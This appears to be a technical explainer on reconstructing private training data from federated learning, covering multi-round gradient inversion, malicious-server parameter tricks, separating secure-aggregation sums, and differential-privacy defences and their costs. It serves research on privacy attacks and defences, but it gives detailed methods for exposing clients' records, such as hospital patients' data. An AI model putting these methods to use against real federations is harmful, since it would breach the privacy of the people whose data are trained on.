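*Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) uses the same structure to find a client's *optimal local model*, the regression it would get by training only on its own data. A passive attacker can calculate this model exactly from *d* + 1 rounds if the client uses its full batch, even if it takes several local steps per round. *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses* (2022) proves that the number of rounds an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to *d*.

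### Different records with identical gradients

The sums 13 and 7 do not determine the two patients' measurements and scores. Measurements of 2.32 and 2.76 with scores of 0.40 and 2.20 give the same sums, and therefore the same gradient at every *w*. These values come from treating the original measurements (3, 2) and scores (1, 2) as two arrows and rotating both by about 16 degrees. Rotation preserves the arrows' lengths and the angle between them, and the data affect the gradient only through these quantities.

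The same is true of any number of records. Let *Q* be a rotation in *n* dimensions, so that *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity matrix. If *QX* replaces the features and *Qs* the labels, then

(*QX*)ᵀ(*QX*) = *X*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*QX* = *X*ᵀ*X*,

and *X*ᵀ*s* stays the same for the same reason. Each rotated record is a blend of real ones, so the gradients alone cannot tell the server what any one patient's record contains. A batch of one is an exception, because the only alternative to the true record is its negative.

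Outside knowledge can remove the ambiguity. If the server knows that there are two patients and that all their values are non-negative whole numbers, then 13 can only be 9 + 4, and the only scores that give 7 are 1 and 2. Two rounds then expose both patients' values completely. The census attack relied on the same restriction.

It would not be enough for the hospital with 1,000 patients. If all its features and labels are yes-or-no attributes, the 230 sums are counts of patients who have one attribute or a pair of them, like the tables that statistical offices publish. Each count carries less than 10 bits of information, so together they carry less than 2,300. Specifying 1,000 arbitrary records of this kind takes about 12,500 bits, even if their order does not matter. The server may still work out some unusual patients' records, but not everyone's.

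### Why non-linear models keep adding equations

In logistic regression and neural networks, changing the parameters alters the records' coefficients by different amounts, and the two sets of sums do not capture these differences. Rotated records therefore no longer give the same gradients.

If a client trains a logistic regression with one weight, a server that sees one round with the weight at 0 and another with it at 1 can distinguish the measurements 3 and 2 from the alternative 2.32 and 2.76. The part of the gradient that comes from the labels does not depend on the weight, so it cancels when the server subtracts one round's gradient from the other's. Between the two rounds, the summed gradient rises by 2.119 for the first pair and by 2.168 for the second.

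The two pairs are harder to tell apart when the weight changes less. If the weight goes only from 0 to 0.1, the gradient rises by 0.3230 for one pair and 0.3232 for the other. At a weight of 0.01, the two differ by about 2 parts in 10 million, which is close to the rounding error of a 32-bit gradient. Making a small change ten times smaller makes the difference about a thousand times smaller.

Consecutive rounds of ordinary training therefore often give nearly the same equations, especially when the learning rate is low or the model has almost stopped changing. A neural network with millions of parameters may in principle give new equations in every round, but many of them will have singular values so small that rounding or slight noise hides the information they add. The same problem affects linear regression. If each gradient in the one-parameter example were off by up to 0.001, two rounds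 with weights 0.1 apart would give the 13 to within 0.02, but two rounds with weights only 0.001 apart could miss it by 2.

### Combining a client's updates over time

When one gradient has fewer entries than the batch has unknowns, extra rounds can supply the missing equations. *Temporal Gradient Inversion Attacks with Robust Optimization* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of LeNet, a small image network with about 50,000 parameters. A batch of 128 small colour photographs has about 393,000 unknowns, so the server needs at least eight gradients to have as many equations as unknowns.

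Their passive attack combines ten gradients of the same batch. It runs a separate gradient-matching search for each one, and regularly replaces the ten versions of each pixel with their median. The median discards searches that have gone wrong, provided that fewer than half of them have. Li and colleagues measured the results by PSNR, on which an extra 10 decibels means a mean squared error ten times smaller:

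| Batch size | One gradient | One gradient with medians | Ten gradients with medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.4 dB | 16.5 dB | 24.9 dB |
| 8 | 13.0 dB | 13.6 dB | 22.2 dB |
| 16 | 12.9 dB | 13.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

For a batch of 8, the extra gradients cut the squared error to about an eighth. Medians alone hardly helped at that batch size, so most of the improvement came from the additional rounds.

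The attack works only if a client reuses the same batch. Li and colleagues identify gradients from the same batch by recovering the labels and then comparing the gradients' directions. For batches of 16 photographs, this grouped the gradients correctly in 76% of cases when there were 10 possible labels, and in every case when there were 100. They also simulated 20 clients with 100 records each and batches of 8. When a tenth of the clients took part in each round, reconstruction quality fell only from 24.4 to 21.8 decibels. But the attack would take much longer, because a client that cycled through 13 fixed batches and took part in every tenth round would need more than a thousand rounds to send ten gradients from the same batch.

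A client that draws its batches at random protects itself better against this attack. There are about 186 billion ways to choose 8 records out of 100, so the same batch will almost never recur. But the gradients still concern the same 100 people, and each new batch has its own sums, so even linear regression keeps providing new equations after *d* + 1 rounds. The server must now work out which records were in each batch. If it knew that and the features, it could use the gradients directly, as it did to recover the hospital's labels.

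If every round uses only new data, each gradient adds new unknowns as well as new equations. Earlier rounds can then help only if the new records resemble the old ones. Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, studied robots that send a gradient for each camera frame. Consecutive frames show much the same room, so the attack uses the frames already reconstructed as a prior for the next. In rooms it had not seen, the attack reached 18.8 decibels and identified the robot's actions almost perfectly. Longer sequences helped, but each extra frame helped less than the one before. The passive server also needed recordings from similar tasks to train the attack.

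Combining gradients can help an attacker even when the rounds are far apart. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?*, attacked recommendation systems in which each user keeps some parameters private. Combining gradients from several training steps made up for the missing parameters and clearly helped even when the steps were as many as 230 apart. The attack worked best early in training and became less effective as the model converged. Shrinking gradients may be one reason. Li and colleagues found that the size of the gradient in LeNet fell about a hundredfold between the first and the hundredth pass through the data.

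### Narrowing the search from round to round

An active server can choose each round's parameters based on what it learned in the previous round, rather than waiting for training to change the model in a useful way. This helps most when a single round can isolate only a few records.

A ReLU neuron responds to the records on one side of a flat boundary. To isolate a record, the boundary has to separate it from all the others. If each record had only two features, the records could be plotted as dots on paper, and a straight line could separate a dot from the rest only if it were at a corner of a rubber band stretched around them all. The shape inside the band is the *convex hull*. Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cutting Through Privacy* that an attack that relies only on isolating records cannot recover more records from one full-batch gradient than the hull has corners,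 whatever parameters the server sets.

For *n* records spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, the expected number of corners grows no faster than *n*^((*d*−1)/(*d*+1)). With two features this is the cube root of *n*, so eight times as many records give only about twice as many corners. The limit is much weaker with many features. At 561 features the exponent is 0.996, so nearly every record could be a corner. Diana and colleagues note that real data often vary in far fewer directions than they have features, which would tighten the limit. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi explain that the limit does not apply to attacks that subtract recovered records, because removing the outer records turns inner ones into corners.

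The 2025 attack avoids the limit in another way. The server gives all the neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases. The weights give each record a position on a line, and each neuron responds to every record beyond its own threshold. Subtracting the gradients of two neurons with neighbouring thresholds leaves only the contribution of the records between them, as with the nightly lupus totals. If nothing is left, the interval is empty and the server ignores it. Otherwise, the server places new thresholds inside the interval in the next round. Once an interval contains a single record, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients gives that record.

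The subtraction works only if each record has the same coefficient at every neuron. To ensure this, the server sets the biases in the final layer to 10²⁵, which is so large that nothing else affects the model's predictions. A client that inspected the parameters would almost certainly notice such a value.

Diana and colleagues tested the attack on photographs and smartphone motion data, with 1,000 neurons. They compared it with an older attack by Franziska Boenisch and colleagues, which they repeated with new random boundaries in each round. The table shows the share of records recovered:

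| Rounds | 512 photographs, chosen thresholds | 4,096 motion records, chosen thresholds | 4,096 motion records, random boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 31.9% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 100% | 70.9% | 0.62% |
| 50 | Complete by round 10 | 99.98% | 2.23% |

Fifty rounds of random boundaries exposed about 90 of the 4,096 motion records, while 50 rounds of chosen thresholds exposed almost all of them. The number of rounds therefore mattered much less than how the server used them. A thousand neurons provide a thousand thresholds per round, so isolating 4,096 records takes at least five rounds. If there are at least as many neurons as records, the number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the batch size.

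Numerical precision eventually limits what more rounds can reveal. The main experiments used 64-bit arithmetic. With 32-bit arithmetic and 1,024 motion records, the attack recovered 99.93% of the records after 20 rounds and no more after 50, which Diana and colleagues attribute to numerical errors. This limit gives clients little protection, since the attack missed less than one record in a thousand on average. A more serious restriction is that the client must send a full-batch gradient of the same data every round. If clients take several local steps per round, the server could set a very low learning rate so that those steps hardly affect the attack, but Diana and colleagues leave clients that train on several smaller batches per round as an open problem.

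### Checking that a record is real

The 2025 attack cannot detect whether an interval contains one record or several, so it keeps splitting every occupied interval until the pieces are narrower than a preset width. This wastes rounds on records it has already isolated. If two records lie closer together than that width, the attack also returns a blend of the two as if it were a real record.

The attack that Diana and colleagues published in April 2026 uses an extra round to test whether an interval contains more than one record. The server changes the weights of the last layer, which changes the records' coefficients, and then returns to the same interval. Suppose the interval contains only the record (2, 1), with a coefficient of 0.2 in one round and 0.1 in the next. The server obtains (0.4, 0.2) and then (0.2, 0.1), which point in the same direction. If the interval also contains the record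 (1, 3), with a coefficient of 0.1 in both rounds, the server obtains (0.5, 0.5) and then (0.3, 0.4). The direction has changed, so the interval must contain more than one record.

In a test on 2,048 records of people's incomes and other personal details, the 2026 attack recovered every record in 11 rounds and had certified them all by the twelfth. The 2025 attack took 20 rounds, even with the ideal width. After four rounds it was ahead, with nearly 1,000 correct records, but it had also produced about 430 false ones, and the server could not tell them apart. The 2026 attack produced no false records at any point. With the width set too large, about 8% of the 2025 attack's results stayed false however many rounds it ran.

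### Hospitals that return and phones that may not

These attacks suit federations of hospitals or other institutions (*cross-silo* federated learning), because the same clients return in every round. If a hospital trains on the same past admissions each time, an active server gets as many attempts as it needs. A passive server also benefits if the model is non-linear and changes enough between rounds.

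In *cross-device* federated learning, where the clients are devices such as phones, a client may take part only once. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi argue that this rules out multi-round attacks. But an active server chooses the participants, so it may be able to attack over several rounds by selecting the same phone whenever that phone is available.

Two rounds, about the average number a phone joined in Google's Japanese keyboard project, can also be enough to reconstruct most of a small dataset. With 32 motion records and 32-bit arithmetic, the 2025 attack recovered a third of the records in the first round and 98% by the second. A phone would be exposed to this attack only if it sent a full-batch gradient of the same records both times. Phones training a keyboard model usually take several local steps, and their owners may type new text between rounds.

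## Does summing over many clients prevent reconstruction?

Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the participating clients' gradients in each round. Different clients take part in different rounds, so the server can compare these sums, as in the earlier example of comparing a hospital's lupus counts on two evenings.

Suppose three clients train a model with a single parameter, and their updates are 3, −4 and 2 in every round:

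| Round | Clients taking part | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 5 |

The first and third sums together contain client 1's update twice and the other two updates once each. Subtracting the second sum leaves twice client 1's update, which is therefore (−1 + 2 + 5)/2 = 3. The same method gives −4 for client 2 and 2 for client 3.

*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) uses this pattern of participation to show how sums can expose individual clients. Its *participation matrix* has one row per round, one column per client, and a 1 wherever a client joined a round. This is Dinur and Nissim's query matrix with clients in place of people and rounds in place of queries. The server normally knows the matrix because it picks the clients. The same matrix applies to every parameter, so a server that can solve for one entry of each update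 can solve for every entry.

*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) proves that its servers learn nothing beyond each round's sum, however many rounds there are. In the three-client example, the server uses only the sums, so the cryptography does not fail. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (Dekker, Erkin and Conti, 2023) observes that many designs nevertheless seem to assume that a series of secure sums is as safe as a single one.

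### What random selection reveals

So and colleagues proved that ordinary random selection eventually exposes everyone if updates never change. Suppose the server picks *K* of *N* clients at random in each round, where *K* and *N* − *K* are both at least some fixed fraction of *N*. After *N* rounds, the server can recover every client's update with probability at least

1 − 2e^(−*c*′*N*),

where *c*′ is a positive constant that depends on the fraction. The probability of failure therefore shrinks exponentially as *N* grows. The proof relies on the fact that a random square matrix of this kind is almost certainly invertible.

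So and colleagues also give a formula for the probability of failure when the server picks each client independently. With 120 clients and a one-in-ten chance of picking each, that probability is below one in a thousand after 120 rounds. When they simulated a server that picked exactly 12 of 120 clients, it could isolate an individual update after almost 120 rounds.

An invertible matrix is enough only if the sums contain no error. The smallest singular value of a random square matrix is usually tiny, so in practice the server needs more rounds than clients.

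Phones in a large federation are much safer from this attack. Google's Japanese keyboard project had 3,000 rounds and about 8.5 million phones, so the server had far fewer equations than unknowns for each parameter. A server can sometimes recover some phones' updates even with too few equations to recover them all, but it probably couldn't here. If Google selected phones at random, hundreds of the 6,500 phones in each round never joined another round. Any weighted combination that includes a round's sum also includes the updates of all those phones, so the server can't isolate one phone by adding and subtracting sums.

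### Drift between rounds

In real training, a client's update changes from round to round because the model changes, and often also because the client draws a new batch. Unchanging updates are the worst case for privacy, according to So and colleagues. To see how much change an attacker can tolerate, we can split each update into the client's average over all rounds and a deviation from that average. The deviations of the clients in a round add up to the error in that round's sum.

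Suppose the deviations are independent and have a typical size of *δ* for a given parameter. The error in a sum of *K* updates is then about √*K* × *δ*. If the number of rounds *T* is well above *N*, least squares recovers each client's average update with a typical error of about

*δ* √(*N* / ((*T* − *N*)(1 − *K*/*N*))).

With 100 clients and 10 per round, this is 1.05*δ* after 200 rounds and about half of *δ* after 500. The attack therefore works well when updates vary little compared with their size, but recovers little about individual parameters when the variation is as large as the updates themselves.

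Picking more clients per round gives little extra protection. Each sum then contains more deviations, but the server also gets more sums that include any given client, and these two effects nearly offset each other unless almost every client takes part. Drift that all clients share protects them better than independent drift, because shared deviations add up instead of partly cancelling. With 10 clients per round, shared drift makes the reconstruction error about three times as large as independent drift of the same size does.

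Updates change least late in training, when the model has almost converged. So and colleagues tested this case with 40 clients, 8 per round, on handwritten digits. They applied least squares to the sums from 40 rounds, starting at round 260, and the average squared error was only 0.17% of the squared size of a client's model. This does not show that the server could recover useful updates, because the error is measured against the whole model rather than the update. The error is about 4% as long as the model, so if an update were 1% as long as the model, the error would be about four times as long as the update. The server also already has the shared model, which may be just as close to each client's model at that stage.

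An active server can remove much of the drift by sending the same model in every round. If the clients also compute full-batch gradients on unchanged data, their updates are identical each time. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a malicious server can also bypass secure aggregation, regardless of the number of clients, by sending them different models.

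### When the server doesn't know who took part

Hiding who takes part in each round makes the server's task harder, since it must then work out both the participation matrix and the updates. This resembles the hidden subset sum problem that arises when a gradient mixes unknown records. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) solves the server's problem using device statistics. Companies that run federated learning monitor how often each device trains, for example to avoid draining its battery.

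Lam and colleagues' attack has three steps:

1. For any one parameter, the sums over all the rounds are a mixture of the clients' attendance records, which are the columns of the participation matrix. Using many parameters, the server works out which lists of numbers could be such mixtures. Every true attendance record is one of them.
2. For each client, an integer program searches for a list of 0s and 1s that fits both these mixtures and the client's participation counts.
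3. With the participation matrix complete, least squares gives each client's average update.

The counts narrow the search. A client's attendance over ten rounds has 1,024 possible patterns. If the server knows that the client took part three times in the first five rounds and twice in the last five, only 100 remain.

In simulations where each client's update stayed the same from round to round, a tenth of the clients took part in each round, and the server had a count of each client's participation for every ten rounds. The server recovered all the participation records of 128 clients from 256 rounds, and of 1,024 clients from 2,048 rounds, but none of the records of 1,024 clients from 1,024 rounds. When half of the counts were missing, it recovered only 1% of the records of 1,024 clients from 2,048 rounds, but all of them from 4,096 rounds.

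Lam and colleagues also tested real updates from 100 clients over 200 rounds, using a small image network. When the server held the model fixed, it recovered the whole matrix in most settings, even though each client took several local steps. When the model trained normally at a low learning rate of 0.001, success depended on the number of local steps per round:

| Local steps per round | Share of participation matrix recovered |
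|---|---|
| 2 to 16 | 100% |
| 32 | 30% to 52% |
| 64 or more | 0% |

This pattern held for both sizes of client dataset and all three batch sizes in the experiment. At a learning rate ten times higher, the attack usually failed even with few passes through the data. Ordinary drift can therefore make the attack fail for a passive server that doesn't know who took part, but an active server can avoid much of the drift.

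### From a client's update to its records

A server that recovers a client's update has only what it would have seen without secure aggregation. It must still infer the records from that update, so batch size, network type and local training still affect reconstruction. Least squares also returns an average of the client's updates over rounds. If the client drew new batches at random, that average mixes many batches, which can make individual records harder to recover.

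Lam and colleagues ran a gradient-matching attack on clients that each held one small photograph. The reconstructed images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, where higher means closer to the original) of 36.5 decibels when the attack used one client's gradient, 18.8 when it used the sum of two clients' gradients, and 6.1 when it used the sum of 32. When the summed gradients were separated exactly, the attack did as well as it had on a single client's gradient.

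The second experiment used clients with 64 photographs each, which made four passes through their data in batches of 16. The attack reached 18.6 decibels when the server had separated one client's update from those of 99 others, and 13.3 decibels when it had only the sum of ten clients' updates. Both experiments counted only the reconstruction closest to a real photograph, so they overstate how well the attack recovers a typical photograph.

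A server may not need a client's whole update to learn something about that client. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, tested whether a passive server could find out which clients held a particular record. The server trains a detector on separate data similar to the clients' own. The detector scores an update by taking a weighted sum of its entries, so the score of the summed update equals the sum of the clients' scores. The server can therefore solve for one number per client instead of thousands or millions, and errors in individual entries have less chance to accumulate.

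In the main experiments, 5 of 50 clients held the target record, and 10 clients took part in each round. The attack needed about 100 rounds, twice the number of clients. Kerkouche and colleagues measured success by the F1 score, which is 100% only if the server identifies every client that holds the record and no others. The score peaked at 79% in one test and 86% in another. It fell when the number of clients rose to 100 or 200, and when clients had more data, because one record then had less effect on the update. This attack assumes the server already knows or suspects what the record contains, but it links the record to a client, which secure aggregation should prevent.

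### Keeping clients together

If ten hospitals all take part in every round, the server receives the sum over the same ten each time and cannot separate them by comparing rounds. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) relies on this in a consortium of pharmaceutical companies. A malicious participant might learn that some company trained on a particular sample, but not which one, provided that all of them join every round. If one company missed a round, the sum from that round and the sum from a full round would differ by that company.

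Because full participation is impractical when clients often go offline, So and colleagues instead divide the clients into fixed batches of *B* clients, which either all take part in a round or all stay out. With eight clients in four pairs, for example, the server might pick two pairs per round. It can never separate the two members of a pair, no matter how it combines the sums.

This slows training, because one missing client keeps its whole batch out of the round. The table covers 120 clients with 12 per round. The share of skipped rounds comes from So and colleagues' formula, assuming each client is unavailable 30% of the time. The accuracy figures come from their tests on small photographs, in which clients were unavailable between 10% and 50% of the time.

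| Clients per batch (*B*) | Possible selections | Rounds skipped | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, dissimilar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random selection) | About 10¹⁶ | Almost none | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 4,060 | 1% | 65.0% | 47.0% |
| 6 | 190 | 30% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| 12 | 10 | 87% | 55.7% | 37.7% |

In these tests, batches of four or six reduce accuracy little or not at all, while batches of 12 reduce it a lot. A proof by So and colleagues also shows that no other scheme with the same guarantee allows more possible selections, as long as at most half of the clients take part in each round.

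The guarantee hides an update among *B* updates, but it does not prevent the server from recovering records from their sum. If six clients each return a gradient averaged over 10 records, their combined gradient is the gradient of a batch of 60 records. Some exact attacks on fully connected networks recover batches larger than 60, although the server would not know which client each record came from.

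### Different sums in the same round

Drift gives no protection if an attacker can see several different sums of the same updates. This can happen in *decentralised learning*, which has no server. The participants form a network, and each computes a secure sum or weighted average of its neighbours' updates. Colluding participants can pool what they see.

Dekker and colleagues studied repeated sums in random networks. Three colluders with 15 neighbours recovered at least one neighbour's private value 11.0% of the time, after an average of 8.8 sums each. Colluders can succeed only if the network contains loops. If the shortest loop has eight links, at least four colluders are needed. These results assume that the colluders have no outside knowledge and that none of them has exactly one honest neighbour, whose value they could find by subtraction.

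Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, show that colluders can separate updates using the sums from a single round, even if they don't know the weights in each average. They treat the weights and updates as a hidden subset sum problem, or a more general version of it, and search for the weights with lattice methods. In the table, a trial succeeds if the search finds every honest participant's true list of weights, usually along with many false ones:

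| Participants | Colluders | Successful trials | Average number of candidate lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 98% | 1,497 |
| 10 | 7 | 92% | 88 |
| 10 | 8 | 100% | 18 |
| 20 | 14 | 72% | 4,053 |
| 20 | 16 | 97% | 328 |

The colluders then use what they know about the network to discard false combinations. Several may remain, but Yu and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs even from some of the wrong ones by running a gradient-inversion attack on the resulting updates.

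The attack needs at least as many colluders as honest participants in the part of the network under attack. It recovers exact updates only in the first round, when everyone starts from the same known model. In later rounds it recovers a participant's model after local training, but not the change from that training. It also fails in a fully connected network with equal weights, because all the colluders see the same average. The attack is therefore most dangerous in sparse networks where most participants collude.

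### How much one client leaks into a sum

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, approach the question without assuming any particular attack. They use *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much the sum reveals about one client's update. The other clients' updates act as noise, so the leakage falls as their number grows. For FedSGD with batch size *b*, it is at most

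(*r*/2) log₂(*N*/(*N* − 1)) + *Cr*/((*N* − 1)*b*)

bits per round. Here *r* is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, and *C* is a constant that depends on how the gradients vary. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*N*.

With 100 clients, the first term is about 7 bits if *r* is 1,000 and about 7,250 bits if *r* is a million. A large model may therefore leak a substantial amount even through a sum over many clients, although an upper bound does not show that it does. In an experiment with 20 clients and a small image network, Elkordy and colleagues estimated the leakage at less than 5% of the information in a client's batch and found that it increased with the number of rounds.

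The bound assumes that all *N* clients take part in every round and that their data come from the same distribution. It does not cover a server that compares sums over different groups of clients. Mutual information is also an average, and *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) points out that worst-case guarantees are stronger because they cover unlikely situations. For example, adding thousands of other users' keyboard updates doesn't hide a rare word that only one user typed.

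## How much noise would be enough, and what does it cost?

Differential privacy compares two databases, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one person's data. A procedure *M* for releasing information is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*] + *δ*.

The earlier noisy histogram meets this condition with *δ* = 0. A small positive *δ* permits rare outputs that exceed the e^*ε* limit. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives typical values of about 1 for *ε* and at most one in a million for *δ*. The limit holds regardless of what the attacker already knows or how they process the output, so the operator doesn't need to predict the attack.

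### Noise for *k* counts

Suppose a hospital answers *k* counting queries and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ* to each answer. This is the *Gaussian mechanism*. Changing one patient's secret changes each count by at most 1. An attacker who knows everyone else's secrets can work out how likely the released answers would be if this patient's secret were 1, and how likely if it were 0. The logarithm of the ratio is the *privacy loss*. The survey by Dwork and colleagues shows that it follows a normal distribution with variance 2*ρ* and a mean of at most

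*ρ* = *k*/(2*σ*²).

Each answer adds to *ρ*, so keeping *ρ* fixed over *k* queries requires noise that grows as √*k*. For *k* = *n* queries, the noise is of order √*n*, which is also the order needed to defeat Dinur and Nissim's efficient attack. Apart from constant factors, full differential privacy for these counts requires no more noise than preventing reconstruction.

The constants matter in practice, however. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, give the standard formula, which for *k* counts is

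*σ* = √*k* × √(2 ln(1.25/*δ*)) / *ε*.

For 10,000 patients and 10,000 counts, with *ε* = 0.5 and *δ* = one in a million, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 1,060, compared with √*n* = 100. The formula holds only for *ε* below 1, and Balle and Wang show that it adds more noise than necessary. Their exact condition reduces the standard deviation to about 806. With that much noise, an attacker who knows everything except one patient's secret, and considers both values equally likely, would guess it correctly at most 52.5% of the time.

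If half the patients have the attribute, a count over a random half of all the patients is about 2,500, so an error of 806 would ruin most studies. But the noise depends on the number of queries, not on the number of people, so it would hardly affect counts in the millions.

Insisting on *δ* = 0 would require far more noise. Steinke calculates that the usual noise for that guarantee has a standard deviation of √2 × *k*/*ε*, or about 28,000 for the 10,000 counts. The noise must be this large because of a worst case that occurs only if all *k* noise values fall on the same side, which has a probability of 2^(−*k*). A positive *δ* lets the operator disregard such events.

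### Clipping and noise in training

One patient can change a count by at most 1, but an unusual record can have a gradient of any size. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, therefore limit each record's influence before adding noise. Their method, *DP-SGD*, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient for each record in it.
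2. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a limit *C*, scale it down to length *C*.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add normal noise with standard deviation *zC* to every entry. The number *z* is the *noise multiplier*.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

Clipping can distort training even without noise. The two patients in the one-parameter example had gradients of 3 and −4, which together led the server to raise *w*. Clipping with *C* = 2 changes them to 2 and −2, which cancel, so the server leaves *w* unchanged.

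After clipping, one record can change the sum by a vector of length at most *C*, however many parameters the model has. One round therefore adds at most 1/(2*z*²) to *ρ*. A larger model needs no more noise in each entry, but it has more entries, so the noise vector is longer, at about *zC*√*d* for *d* parameters. With 6 million parameters and *z* = 1, that is about 2,450*C*. If 6,500 phones each clip their update to length *C*, the sum is at most 6,500*C* long, and usually much shorter because the updates point in different directions.

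Denoising can recover some accuracy without weakening the privacy guarantee. Balle and Wang give a rule for true values that follow a normal distribution around zero. If the true values are typically as large as the noise, halving each noisy value halves the average squared error.

If every record takes part in all *T* rounds, *ρ* grows to *T*/(2*z*²), so *z* must grow as √*T* to keep *ρ* fixed. The extra noise is needed because a server that received the same gradient 3,000 times could average the copies and reduce the noise by a factor of √3,000, or about 55. For *ε* = 0.5 and *δ* = one in a million, one round needs a *z* of about 8 and 3,000 rounds need about 441, which still leaves noise of about 8*C* after averaging. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) proves that the losses add up in the same way when each release depends on earlier ones, as gradients do.

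Random batches reduce the loss because a record that is absent from a batch contributes nothing. If each record enters a batch with probability *q*, Abadi and colleagues prove that the required noise multiplier is proportional to

*q*√(*T* ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*,

within a certain range of settings. In their example, batches contain 1% of the records, *z* is 4, *T* is 10,000 and *δ* is one in 100,000, which gives an *ε* of about 1.26. With the same *z* and every record in every step, *ε* would be about 420.

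That comparison makes small batches look better than they are, because step 4 divides the noise by the batch size. A full batch has 100 times as many records, so its *z* can be 100 times larger for the same noise in the average gradient. When the noise is measured on the average gradient, *q* cancels out of the formula, so random batches save computation but do not let the operator add less noise to the average.

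They also help only against an attacker who doesn't know which records are in each batch. A server that picks clients at random still knows which ones took part. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) shows how much this knowledge can matter in attacks on finished models trained without noise. Attackers who knew the random seed used to shuffle the data succeeded even when the batches were small. Without the seed, success depended on settings such as the learning rate.

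Who adds the noise also matters. If the server adds it, the server first receives the exact updates, unless secure aggregation hides them from it. Under *local differential privacy*, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update before sending it. The sum over 6,500 phones then contains about 81 times as much noise as if the server had added it once.

### Compression, rounding and a little noise

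Many systems already alter gradients to save bandwidth, for example by sending only the largest entries or keeping fewer digits. These changes can make an attack fail, but they do not guarantee privacy. A fixed rule always turns the same data into the same output. If changing one record changes that output, an attacker who knows the other records can tell the two cases apart with certainty. This happened with one in five starting totals when the hospital rounded its lupus figures.

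Compression may also leave far more numbers than an attacker needs. Keeping 1% of a gradient with 6 million entries leaves 60,000 numbers, whereas ten patients with 20 features each have 200 unknown values. Tan, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* that such methods have no theoretical guarantee, so an operator cannot set them to a chosen level of protection.

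If the client clips its gradients, even a small amount of noise gives a calculable privacy guarantee, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. With *z* = 0.1, a single round can have a *ρ* of 50, which is high enough for a well-informed attacker to tell almost with certainty whether a record was in the batch. The same noise might defeat an attack that looks for exact zeros in the gradient, so an operator who tested only that attack could wrongly conclude that the records were safe.

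### Why private training loses accuracy in high dimension

The strongest limits on private training come from *fingerprinting codes*, which cryptographers designed to catch film pirates. A studio hides a different pattern of marks in each distributor's copy. Dishonest distributors can combine their copies to disguise the source, but the code still lets the studio identify at least one of them. In 2014, Mark Bun, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan applied the idea to databases, with records in place of the marked copies and published averages in place of the pirated film. If the averages are accurate, an attacker can identify somebody whose record went into them. Differential privacy rules this out, so a differentially private mechanism cannot publish averages that accurate.

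The survey by Dwork and colleagues describes a simple attack of this kind. The attacker has noisy averages of *d* yes-or-no attributes over the *n* people in a database, and knows all *d* attributes of a target and of one random member of the wider population. The attacker measures how closely each person matches the averages, and concludes that the target is in the database if the target matches much more closely.

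A person in the database pulls each average towards their own value by about 1/*n*, so over *d* attributes these pulls add up to about *d*/*n*. Chance differences between two people are about √*d*. The combined pull therefore stands out once *d* exceeds roughly *n*², even if the averages are typically off by a quarter of their range. The attack needs fewer attributes when the averages are more accurate. For 1,000 people, it needs on the order of a million attributes when the averages are that crude, but only about a thousand when the errors are no larger than ordinary sampling error and the attacker has a larger comparison group. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms. The attack can identify at least one person in the database, but it does not expose everyone.

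Averages are also the simplest trained model, because the *d* numbers that minimise the total squared distance to a set of records are the averages of those records. In 2014, Raef Bassily, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta extended the limit to other models. For a broad class of losses, they showed that on some datasets any differentially private training method must miss the lowest possible average loss by an amount proportional to √*d*/(*εn*), unless the error is already as large as it can be. Noisy gradient descent comes within logarithmic factors of this limit. Offsetting a hundredfold increase in parameters therefore takes ten times as many records.

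*Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width* (2016) states the limit on averages for values of *δ* somewhat below 1/*n*. Some upper bound on *δ* is necessary, because a curator could publish one randomly chosen person's full record and still satisfy differential privacy with *δ* = 1/*n*.

The fingerprinting attacker behind these limits already has the target's whole record and learns only that it was in the database, whereas Dinur and Nissim's attacker recovers unknown secrets. Fingerprinting does, however, work despite much larger errors. Hiding who is in the data therefore requires this loss of accuracy, but preventing reconstruction alone might require less.

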